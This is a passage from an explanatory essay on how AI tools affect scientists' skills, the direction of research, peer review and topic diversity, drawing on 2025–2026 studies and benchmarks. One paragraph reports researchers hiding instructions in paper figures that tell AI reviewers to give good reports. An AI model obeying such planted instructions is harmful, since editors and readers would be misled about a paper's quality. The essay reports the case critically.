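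Using AI can also make people better at a job even after they lose access to it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, calls this a "trainer effect" and contrasts it with the more familiar benefit of using AI as a tool. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support workers who had been using an AI assistant remained faster during outages, when they had to answer customers without it. They may have learned good answers by seeing them many times. Customer-support problems recur much more often than research problems do, so scientists might gain less in this way.

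### What AI-written dissertations reveal

A field relies on its doctoral students to carry on its skills. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) looked for AI-generated text in the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned US STEM doctorates between 2019 and May 2026. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector, and used a random sample of full texts to check that the abstracts were representative.

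The researchers found no AI writing in dissertation abstracts before 2023. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the share of abstracts flagged since then: 1.7% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. The figure was 36% in mathematics and computer science. Pangram judged 90% of the flagged abstracts to be entirely AI-written. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations mention any use of AI, so at least five in six of the students whose abstracts were flagged that year seem not to have disclosed it.

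Gross and colleagues argue that writing forces scientists to state their ideas exactly, and that they often discover in doing so that an argument fails. Students who don't do their own writing may miss some of this training. This is plausible, and the hypothetical graduate student with her review article had the same problem. But the data only show who wrote the words. A student could do three years of careful experiments, understand them thoroughly and let an AI system write the summary. Gross and colleagues had Claude draft parts of their own paper, which they then revised heavily, and this is no reason to think they don't understand it.

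To get closer to measuring skill, the researchers linked graduates to their LinkedIn profiles. Among those who had also done their first degree in the United States, AI users were 17% less likely to enter academic research and 16% more likely to go into industry, 李 reports. Comparing graduates within the same programme and year rules out some explanations, but not the simplest one, which Gross himself suggests: students already planning to leave academia may care less about how anyone judges their dissertation. Industry also needs capable scientists, so a career choice is a very indirect sign of what someone can do. The 29% is best treated as a measure of how many new scientists could have missed some practice.

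Universities could learn much more with little extra work, because most doctoral candidates already defend their dissertations before a committee. Examiners could ask each candidate to redo one analysis from the dissertation without AI, and record the marks. This would provide reconstruction test results for most new PhDs in the country.

### Isn't it normal to lose old skills?

Someone could accept this evidence without being troubled by it. Scientists once used logarithm tables to multiply, and hardly anyone regrets that they stopped. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accountants, who were free to look for better tax strategies once software did the raw calculation. Programmers who forget the details of Trio but direct ten AI agents may well produce better software than before.

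The reply is right about many skills. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because minor coding errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search. The World Bank's research department used to give applicants for research jobs a take-home coding task. According to the World Bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world*, a good solution was once a reasonable sign of skill. Singh and colleagues report that AI agents now score between 77% and 81% on the department's test. A department that kept hiring on those scores would be selecting for a skill that AI can supply.

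Accountants who have forgotten long division are still liable for their accounts. They can safely forget it because their software's arithmetic almost never fails and because they would notice an absurd total. Research code written by AI is less dependable. Singh and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents that could run and revise their own code got 97% of econometric tasks right. In all the remaining tasks, the code ran without an error message but returned a wrong number. To catch such errors, a person needs some idea of what the right number would look like, but she gets little practice because they occur in only about three of every hundred tasks.

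Defenders of the tools can answer that another AI system will catch the error. The 99% figure makes this a serious answer, provided the two systems don't miss the same errors. The calculator comparison also fails here, because a company can change or retire an AI model, raise its price, or cut off a whole country. Many firms make calculators, and nobody can withdraw one you already own.

Being able to work without one particular AI system is different from being able to work without any. A laboratory that can switch to another company's model within a week has little to fear from a price rise, even if its staff have forgotten how to do the analysis by hand, but it would still be helpless against a mistake that all the models make. Almost every laboratory should keep the ability to switch, because doing so takes little effort. Keeping the ability to work without AI takes time that people could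 spend on research, so a field might reasonably decide to keep it only for the methods on which many other results depend, share that work among a few groups, and knowingly let the other skills go.

### Switching the AI off on purpose

A field could set aside a day or two each year to test whether its researchers can redo work without AI. Organisers would choose the teams and tasks at random, as for a comprehension exam. Each team would get the data, ordinary software and published papers, but no language models or agents. The organisers would have to fix the list of banned tools in advance and hold the sessions in person. Brodeur and colleagues had to trust their AI-led teams to follow the rules, and the temptation to cheat would be stronger if employers were going to see the scores.

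The tasks should include rebuilding at least one analysis from raw data and checking at least one set of code that has known errors. For each team, the organisers would record whether it finished, how long it took, how many errors it found and, if it failed, whether it lacked skill or something else. In laboratory sciences, a few teams could also carry out a standard procedure at the bench, although the cost would limit how many could do so.

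One year's score means very little without an earlier score to compare it with. The baseline would ideally date from before 2023, but where none exists, it is better to collect one now than later. Some fields already have usable records, such as the results from Brodeur and colleagues' human-only teams and clinics' detection rates. Departments that kept the marks from old qualifying exams could use those. Later tests should reuse some old tasks that were never made public, so that a change in the tasks' difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in people's ability.

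Each test needs a fairly large number of teams. Suppose 30 of 40 teams (75%) succeed in the first test and 24 of 40 (60%) two years later. That is a fall of 15 percentage points, but with so few teams the true change could be anything from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 5. With 160 teams each time and the same percentages, it would lie between a fall of 25 points and a fall of 5. With three people per team, each test would take nearly 500 researchers for a day, which a large field could manage every other year. A field too small for that could instead compare the same people over time, which takes fewer of them but would miss differences between generations.

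A fall wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, since training budgets and students' backgrounds also change. The organisers could ask how much each team normally uses AI and compare the trends for heavy and light users. If heavy users fell from 75% to 60% and light users from 75% to 70%, something other than their own AI use probably explains about 5 points of the heavy users' 15-point fall. The other 10 might be due to AI, unless the heavy users' results were already following a different trend.

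People who fail should get a second attempt after a week of practice. Someone who hasn't written her own statistical code for two years will be slow on the first morning. The field has lost very little if she is back to her old standard by Friday, but a great deal if she needs a year or if no one is left who could teach her. A one-day score can't separate these cases, which call for completely different responses.

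Laboratories also get an unplanned version of the test whenever an AI service goes down. Most people presumably wait for it to come back. With little effort, laboratories could get a rough first estimate of how much people can do without the AI by recording which work stopped, which continued and who knew how to continue it.

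## Who chooses the questions and judges the answers?

Laboratory staff who can keep working when an AI system is down may still have let it choose what they work on. A statistician might be able to redo every analysis by hand, and so get full marks on tests of skill, but never have turned down a question the system proposed. Finding out whether people direct research requires checking who made particular decisions.

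### Six decisions in a research project

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a complete AI scientist would explain observations, come up with hypotheses, choose and run experiments to distinguish between them, interpret the results and revise its beliefs. This list covers most of scientists' daily work, but it leaves out the choice of subject beforehand and other people's acceptance of the result afterward, and human direction matters a great deal in both.

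Suppose a laboratory uses an AI agent to study why some corals survive hot summers. An observer could look for records of six decisions.

| Decision | In the coral project | What could show who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the question | Someone suggests that the algae living in the coral matter more than the coral's own genes | The first dated note or message with the idea in it |
| Selecting it | The laboratory drops two other ideas to make room | The list of candidates and the reasons for refusing each |
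| Setting the method | Heated tanks or reef surveys, and what counts as survival | The plan, and any changes to it before the data came in |
| Deciding when to stop | Ending after three species, or going on to ten | Who ended the work, and whether they had agreed on a rule |
| Interpreting the result | Whether the finding applies to wild reefs | Drafts of the conclusion, with each change |
| Accepting the work | Reviewers and an editor let it into a journal | The reviews, and what the authors changed because of them |

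Deciding when to stop is the easiest of these to overlook. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, and each has the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that stops at the first positive result will therefore often report an effect that isn't there. A scientist who reads only that last analysis may have lost control of the study, even if she chose the question and wrote the conclusion herself.

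Different people or systems can make the six decisions, so a single score for how far humans direct a field would not show which decisions humans had handed over. Letting an agent choose the method is usually less serious than letting it choose the question.

### Why a signature is weak evidence

A signature is the easiest record of human direction to collect. It usefully shows who will answer for the work, but it looks the same whether the scientist thought about a proposal for a week or approved it in three seconds along with forty others.

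An observer can learn more from rejections, but counting them can mislead. Suppose the agent ranks 100 hypotheses about coral and the laboratory can afford to test 10. The scientist has to reject 90 whatever she thinks, and if she takes the agent's top 10, the budget explains every rejection. A better measure is how many of her 10 differ from the agent's top 10. If only four are the same, her choice changed six experiments. But picking at random would change about nine, so she should also have to give reasons that a colleague can check, such as "Both hypotheses predict the same result, so this experiment can't separate them," rather than "Not promising."

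Scientists also turn down ideas for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 AI models propose hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the preprints' authors to rate them. The 5,259 scientists who gave usable ratings were more willing to pursue a hypothesis if it resembled their own, although they rated such hypotheses as less novel. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, even when they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or likely truth. They may just have had less time. Either way, a high rejection rate in a senior professor's laboratory might be more a result of habit than of judgment about the ideas.

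A scientist's agreement with an AI system is just as ambiguous, because a good system will often propose what a good scientist would have chosen anyway. She could write down her own choice before seeing the system's proposals, so that an observer can count how often she switches and ask why. The observer could also plant some proposals with a known flaw, such as an experiment without a control group, and count how many she approves. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If she approves 15 of 20 flawed proposals, the observer can conclude very little from her approval of the others.

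### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

Companies that run AI systems already hold a large record of who proposes what. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists in an OpenAI programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. To protect the scientists' privacy, software sorted each message by the kind of task, and the researchers saw only the categories. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

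About 68% of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. A Chinese news summary of the study describes how the work was divided within those messages.

| What the scientist wanted | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Help with a specific problem that the scientist supplied | 35% |
| Improvements to an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| Research questions from ChatGPT | 23% |
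| Something that fitted none of these | 6% |

Scientists brought the problem or idea about three times as often as they asked the AI for one. Liao and colleagues add that this depends on the stage of the work. Scientists looking for a direction often ask the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they are working on a specific question, they usually supply the question or idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it.

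This is somewhat reassuring, but a share of messages isn't a share of ideas. Suppose a biologist asks ChatGPT for ten possible questions, likes one, and sends nine more messages to improve it. The software could classify one message as seeking a question and nine as developing an idea she already had, giving ChatGPT 10% of the credit for a project it started. It could also give ChatGPT too much credit if she disliked all ten questions and went back to her own. Liao himself says it's still unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers, according to a Chinese news report, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). Finding out would take a different study that followed each idea from its first appearance until it was published or abandoned.

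The study measures oversight by how often scientists came back to ChatGPT to have an answer clarified, checked or revised. They did so after about a third of requests, including 38% for writing and 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. It's hard to say whether a third is a lot, because the measure counts "Make this paragraph shorter" as a follow-up but misses a scientist who runs the code on her own computer, finds it wrong and rewrites it. More usefully, the study found that, within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. Someone who accepted everything wouldn't show that pattern, though harder requests may also just get worse answers. In the survey, 45% named the time they spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, so scientists do a good deal of checking.

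These figures all come from one company's users, who had signed up because they wanted the tool. If any of them also asked Claude for ideas, the data don't include those conversations. No person checked the software's labels against the messages. Chatterji and Shan work for OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there. None of this makes the figures wrong, but they would be more credible if outsiders had chosen the questions and categories. Outsiders can do this without exposing anyone's chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, set their own research questions and studied about 250,000 Claude conversations through a system designed to protect privacy.

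Who proposes hypotheses also affects what kind a field gets. Scientists sometimes predict that an expected effect doesn't exist, for example that a popular supplement has no influence on memory. Bao and colleagues found such predictions in only 0.8% of papers, and every model they tested made them far less often than that. In about nine out of ten cases where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. But hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as varied as the human ones.

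### How much steering did the mathematics need?

In mathematics, an observer can at least be sure what the answer was and whether it's right, so it's easier to see what people contributed. Three AI results from 2026 involved very different amounts of human guidance.

The best-described case of light guidance is from August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (other copies of the model working on parts of the task) while he sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

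That time, Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous best of 41.6%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis. It obtained the result by combining recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

The six decisions were split in an unusual way here. Sumner proposed a question, but Claude answered a different one. Nobody had asked for a better percentage, which came out of the failed attempt on something else. Claude chose the methods. Sumner clearly decided to keep going, and without that decision there would have been 650 failed ideas and no theorem. At the end, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the argument and wrote a short note explaining it to specialists. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper, which built on the work of four mathematicians, including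 Goldston.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much humans guided a result. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, but a prompt that states a precise conjecture can contain decades of human judgment about which questions are worth asking, which a hundred messages of encouragement would not. For each October result, an observer would want to know who picked the problem, how many others the model tried and failed to solve, and who decided which answers deserved a paper.

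Alpöge gave the most mathematical guidance of the three. He says he steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His control over the method therefore shrank as the work went on, which a record naming him only as the person in charge would not show.

Expert guidance may have made the difference between 67.2% in August and the full theorem in November, but Anthropic's models could also have improved in those three months. Three cases are too few to separate the two explanations. A fair comparison would be to give one model the same unsolved problem several times, half of the time with an expert's early suggestions and half without. The problem would have to be new, so that the model couldn't look up the solution.

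### Can AI systems judge what is worth doing?

Choosing between ideas is becoming a bigger part of scientists' work. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, of whom about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25% said it had shrunk. If AI systems could choose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory as well as experts can, people would give up less by letting them. Two benchmarks published in 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether they can.

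*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark tests only the last two. It consists of eight machine-learning tasks, each with a fixed goal, such as training the best possible model of a certain kind. The AI system being tested describes an experiment in words, without writing code. A second AI system, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment and reports back, and the first system decides what to try next. Each attempt has 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

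The main score is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed

where both have reached the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model got there in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came out at 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt.

The transcripts are less favorable to Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much the score varied by luck alone. The strongest human experts began by measuring this variation, and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 model submissions they examined or in any of the human ones, so these tasks may not require much invention. They also hid the scoring rule on four tasks, which is closer to ordinary research, where researchers aren't given a number to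 improve. With the rule hidden, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts had worked with the rule visible.

The other benchmark is *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and the 50% expected from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best original result is barely distinguishable from guessing. For the same reason, a score a little under 50% wouldn't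 show that a model has bad taste.

The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different. In TasteVal, a model tries something, sees a score and tries again, so it loses only an hour or two on a poor idea. In TASTE, it gets one guess and no feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences, while their own benchmark scores them against what actually happened. A model with unusual but excellent judgment would do badly on TASTE, and the only way to tell would be to carry out both proposals in a pair and compare the results. That seems unlikely to explain scores near chance, but it would be worth testing on a few pairs.

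Choosing a research question is more like TASTE. A scientist commits to a problem with very little feedback and may wait years to learn whether she chose well. Jaffe and Sherburn set every problem in TasteVal in advance and list this among the benchmark's limitations, so Torres (2026) goes too far in *No. 030* in taking it to suggest that AI is approaching the ability to direct research programmes. TasteVal does support letting a good model plan the next experiment once people have settled on a measurable goal, provided someone checks that the improvements are larger than luck alone would produce.

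### AI systems as referees

AI systems are also taking over part of the work of judging finished research. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a Google system that receives a research problem from a human expert and does everything else by itself, from forming hypotheses to producing a paper with working code. According to its developers, AI review agents gave the system's papers higher average ratings than human papers accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences.

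We have good reason to distrust that comparison. When Bao and colleagues asked AI judges to rate the novelty of hypotheses from 1 to 9, one judge gave the AI-generated ones an average of 7.30 and the human authors' own 6.20. Another gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The judges also rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, including ideas that experts rated harshly, and none of their ratings correlated with the experts' at more than 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement). The judges were 2025 models rating short hypotheses rather than whole papers, so a current reviewer may well be better, but ScientistTwo's developers would have to show that. Their other claim, that its solutions outperform the best human ones, is more credible because anyone with the code can rerun the comparison.

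A judge can choose the wrong winner even if its scores look right on average. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges with a human panel on research proposals that address the same question. GPT-4.1 matched the panel's scores almost as well as an individual human reviewer did, but the AI judges as a group agreed less with the panel about which proposals were better. This matters to a funder with one grant to give, who needs the ranking to be right even if every score is a point too high.

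In *A Society of AI Scientists*, summarised by Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors ran a much larger experiment, with 936 autonomous agents working for twelve weeks across 35 laboratories operated by people. The agents produced 936 studies and exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves. Raters compared the studies with recent human preprints without knowing which were which, and scored the agents' work higher for rigour and cautious claims but lower for novelty and significance. This fits the benchmark results fairly well, since the agents could carry out a study properly but were weaker at finding one worth doing.

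The researchers have released the whole archive, including the papers, code, reviews and chat logs, which would be very useful for studying the six decisions. Someone could draw 50 of the studies at random, trace each question back to the message where it first appeared, and see who dropped the alternatives and why. Few human laboratories could offer a comparable record, because scientists settle so much of this in informal conversation.

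Human journals keep reviews private, so the extent of AI reviewing is harder to establish. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in the ChatGPT study used the chatbot to assess manuscripts. *How scientists are using AI in 2026* (Margolis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of academics said they had used AI tools while reviewing. These figures may not conflict, because the first comes from the chats of one company's users over a few months and the second from people's memory of ever having used AI this way. Both figures also combine reviewers who do their own reviewing but ask AI to explain an unfamiliar test with reviewers who paste in the manuscript and submit the reply.

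Detectors measure that second habit more directly. In late 2025 Pangram, whose detector flagged the AI-written dissertations, screened the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and judged about 21% of them to be entirely AI-written. Machine-learning researchers probably use AI more than most scientists, so the figure doesn't represent science as a whole. Here too, a detector shows only who wrote the words, and the reviewer may have reached the verdict herself.

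Some authors evidently expect a machine to read their work. Torres describes how a researcher, Nick Brown, found hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a good report in the figures of published papers. These instructions don't affect a person who reads the paper herself, so they work only when a reviewer has left the reading to an AI.

AI can still help reviewers. Google's Deep Review checks manuscripts for mathematical errors and logical gaps. On a small test, its predecessor found 26 of 29 known errors in proofs, compared with 16 for a single prompt to Gemini, though it also sometimes flagged correct proofs as wrong. Editors should accept this kind of help, but they should still decide for themselves whether a paper matters, the question on which AI judges have done worst. Journals could check whether editors do this by recording what the AI recommended, what the editor decided, and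 how often the two differed. If an editor agreed with the AI 500 times in a row, the journal could send her a few papers with flaws that the AI is known to miss.

### When companies choose the problems

So far, scientists have usually chosen the problems they work on. AI companies now influence that choice too, most obviously by doing research themselves. Anthropic has started a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases. R&D World reports that the company presented the programme as a way to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies it wants as customers, and didn't say what it would do with a promising drug. Patients might benefit anyway. Existing funders and drug companies have left these diseases alone, so a commercial motive doesn't by itself show that the choice is bad.

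Companies also give grants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* mentions a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to outside research. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* says that the company has backed hundreds of projects with extra usage credits. These grants are small compared with public funding, since the US National Institutes of Health alone spends more than $40 billion a year. Free access to a chatbot leaves scientists free to choose their own questions. Usage credits do so only partly, because they are most useful for projects that need a lot of AI and no use to, for example, a botanist who wants to spend two summers counting orchids.

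The strongest influence on which questions scientists study may be what the models are good at. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that scientists use AI most where it already performs well and less on the problems they call hardest. This is sensible, but it means that a company which makes its next model better at chemistry than at ecology could shift scientists' effort towards chemistry without awarding any grants, and perhaps without intending to.

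Developers prefer problems with answers they can check. In September 2026 Samuel Rodriques, of the AI research organisations Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, published twelve "Millennium Problems for biology". As Torres notes, he included only problems whose solutions an ordinary laboratory can test within days to weeks. This has the advantage that humans can still judge the answers, but it rules out questions such as whether a drug taken at forty prevents dementia at eighty. If several companies adopt lists like this one, others will have to pursue such questions.

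Public funders also steer research, and not always wisely. They differ from companies partly in how much outsiders can see. A public funder normally announces its priorities, invites proposals, asks outside scientists to rank them and accounts for the money to a government. Rejected applicants often get reasons. A company can choose a problem quickly and never disclose what it turned down. The contrast is limited, though, because charities and drug companies have always chosen in private. A protein design competition run by Anthropic and the testing company Adaptyv was even more open in one respect, because the organisers published the AI prompt that determines which entries get laboratory tests. They didn't document the software that runs the prompt, however, so an entrant who lost couldn't fully reconstruct why.

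A company can supply the research tool, pay for the research and compete for the result, a combination with no real equivalent among funders. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether extensive work that he and Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could have contributed. OpenAI investigated and denied it, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026). Grant reviewers also see their rivals' unpublished ideas, and some have surely profited from them, but rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest bind those reviewers, and an applicant can complain to a funder that isn't competing for the result. A mathematician who doubts a company's account has to rely on the company's own investigation.

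The tests for individual scientists work for companies too. A company could publish the problems it considered and declined, with its reasons, and say whether the question behind each result came from its staff, an outside scientist, a public body or a model. It could also let outsiders influence its decisions. In September nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, formed a group to advise OpenAI on how to release its unpublished results. They take no payment from AI companies. Their names on the announcement are a kind of signature, but a list of the changes they requested and how OpenAI responded would be better evidence of their influence.

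## What do publication records and surveys show about where science is heading?

Publication databases let researchers compare thousands of papers to see whether a whole field is drifting towards the same few topics, which a record of who made each decision in one laboratory can't show. The results are hard to interpret, though. Scientists may concentrate on a topic because they decided that it matters, or only because their tools work well there.

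*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) is the most ambitious comparison so far. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI instead of using it to study something else.

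### Finding the papers that use AI

Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI papers in a set of 41 million, using their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from well-known AI journals and conferences as examples of AI use, and on a random sample of other papers as examples without it. They then used the model to help find more journals that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again on papers from those journals. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

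"AI" here includes statistical methods from the 1980s and 1990s as well as neural networks and chatbots, so most of the evidence is about tools much older than ChatGPT. The model also misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't mention. A chemist who asked a chatbot what to study next and then did ordinary experiments would count as not using AI, although her case matters a great deal to whether humans still direct research.

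Experts labelled 1,320 papers to check the model, which achieved an F1-score of 0.875. (This score combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of papers using AI that the model finds, and 1 is perfect.) That is a good score, but papers using AI are so rare that even a tiny error rate could matter. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.5% of papers that don't use AI, that would be about 205,000 papers, two-thirds of all those it flagged. The same rate would cause only six or seven mistakes in the experts' sample. The true rate may be much lower, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

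### How much individual scientists gain

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first research project 1.37 years earlier.

These are the study's most quoted numbers, but they are weak evidence of what AI does for a scientist. The study counts a scientist as an AI user if she has published at least one AI paper, so prolific scientists are more likely to qualify. If every paper had a 2% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, and AI had no effect on output, someone with 5 papers would have about a 10% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 50 papers would have about a 64% chance. AI users would still look far more productive than other scientists.

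The supplement to Hao and colleagues' study makes a fairer comparison, between 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers and 1,926 who never used it but had received similar numbers of citations up to then. By their tenth year, the AI users were getting 24% more citations a year and publishing 10% more papers. Most of the threefold difference in output therefore seems to come from differences between the scientists who take up AI and those who don't. Even the 10% could overstate AI's effect, since a scientist who starts using AI may have just joined a richer laboratory.

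Teams behind AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists (people who had not yet led a project), while other teams had 2.89. If AI is doing work that beginners used to learn from, this difference is worrying because fields may not be passing on their skills. But AI papers may more often involve computing than laboratory work, and computing needs fewer people with or without AI. Comparing AI papers with other computational papers would help to separate these explanations.

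### Measuring the range of topics

To measure how much ground a set of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used a program called SPECTER 2.0. It turns each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and gives papers on similar subjects similar lists. The numbers work like map coordinates, except that there are 768 of them instead of two. For a batch of n papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, the researchers found the average position, c, and defined

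knowledge extent = the largest distance from any pᵢ to c

They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field, compared the extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. Equal batch sizes matter because a bigger batch usually includes more unusual papers. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

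According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but the researchers compared AI papers with other papers from the same fields, not science before and after AI. If AI papers cluster together and other research continues as before, the range of topics studied across science doesn't shrink. It shrinks only if scientists write AI papers instead of papers on more distant topics.

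Knowledge extent also depends on a single paper, the one furthest from the average. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated a second measure, entropy, which reflects how evenly all the papers are spread. AI papers scored lower on that too, so a few outliers can't explain the result.

Shared vocabulary is a more serious problem. A paper that uses AI to track asteroids and one that uses it to diagnose skin cancer may both mention neural networks and training data. The program could then place them closer together than two ordinary papers on the same subjects, even though the subjects are no more alike. A good check would be to measure the extent of papers that share another method, such as electron microscopy. If their extent is also about 5% smaller, the AI result would mean very little. The researchers compared AI with nanotechnology when they studied citations, and the same comparison would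 be just as useful here.

Shared wording has already misled researchers in a similar case. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured topic diversity in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 by comparing the terms in random pairs. Health and life sciences appeared to be losing diversity, and faster after 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Most of the decline disappeared once the researchers removed 105 standard phrases that journals had started to print about things like licences and authors' roles. The papers' subjects had hardly become more alike.

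### How everyone can gain while the field shrinks

If the narrowing is real, scientists could be causing it even as each of them does better, as a small example shows. Five scientists work on topics at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 along a line, and each writes one paper a year. Scientists cite each other only if their topics are at most 1 apart, so nobody gets cited.

Then everyone gets an AI tool that helps them write faster, but only on topics between 2 and 6, where there is plenty of data. The scientist at 0 moves to 3, and the one at 8 moves to 5.

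| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Papers a year for each scientist | 1 | 2 |
| Scientists whom a colleague might cite | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Knowledge extent | 4 | 2 |

All five scientists have gained, but the range of topics has halved. The two who moved have no reason to go back, because each would again be writing one uncited paper a year. If position 0 was a rare disease with few patients and little data, research on it has stopped, although nobody decided that it should.

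Hao and colleagues think something like this is happening, because AI use is more common in topics with abundant data. They estimated how much data a topic has from how often its papers mention words such as "dataset". The correlation between this estimate and AI use rose from 0.24 up to 2014 to 0.43 since 2023. Part of this may be circular, because AI papers tend to mention datasets anyway. Topics where funders were especially likely to support AI research had hardly any more of it than other topics, which suggests that scientists were following the data rather than a funder's plan. This is the study's most useful evidence about direction, though it is indirect.

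Research can narrow without people losing control of it. In 2020, thousands of scientists set aside their work to study one virus. Measures of breadth would have shown a contraction, but the shift was a clear collective decision. AI can also broaden research. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold drew basic research towards less-studied proteins.

It isn't obvious that narrowing does much harm either. When the researchers compared 252 subfields, those that covered more ground were cited about as much as those that covered less. They conclude that variety doesn't harm a field, but by this measure, neither does a lack of it. The harm might not show up in citations, though, because nobody can cite research that was never done.

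### Follow-up papers that ignore each other

Hao and colleagues also looked at what happens after a paper appears. If n later papers cite it, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them, and in each pair the newer paper could cite the older one. If k of them do, then

engagement = k ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

For example, 5 follow-up papers make 10 pairs. If the newer paper cites the older one in 3 of those pairs, engagement is 30%. Papers that followed AI research had 22% less engagement than papers that followed other research. The researchers call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's work.

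A more innocent explanation is that scientists often cite an AI paper because they used its method, and a biologist and a geologist who used the same method have no reason to cite each other. This fits the study's finding that papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers.

The formula also gives lower scores to popular papers. If 10 follow-up papers contain 20 citations to each other, there are 20 citations among 45 pairs, and engagement is 44%. If 100 follow-up papers cite each other at the same rate, there are 200 citations among 4,950 pairs, and engagement is 4%. AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as others, so the comparison is fair only between papers with similar numbers of citations. Low engagement may still signal a problem in a single specialty where everyone ought to know each other's work. Across all of science,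 it is weak evidence about whether people are talking to each other, and even weaker evidence about who is choosing the questions.

### Slower turnover before chatbots

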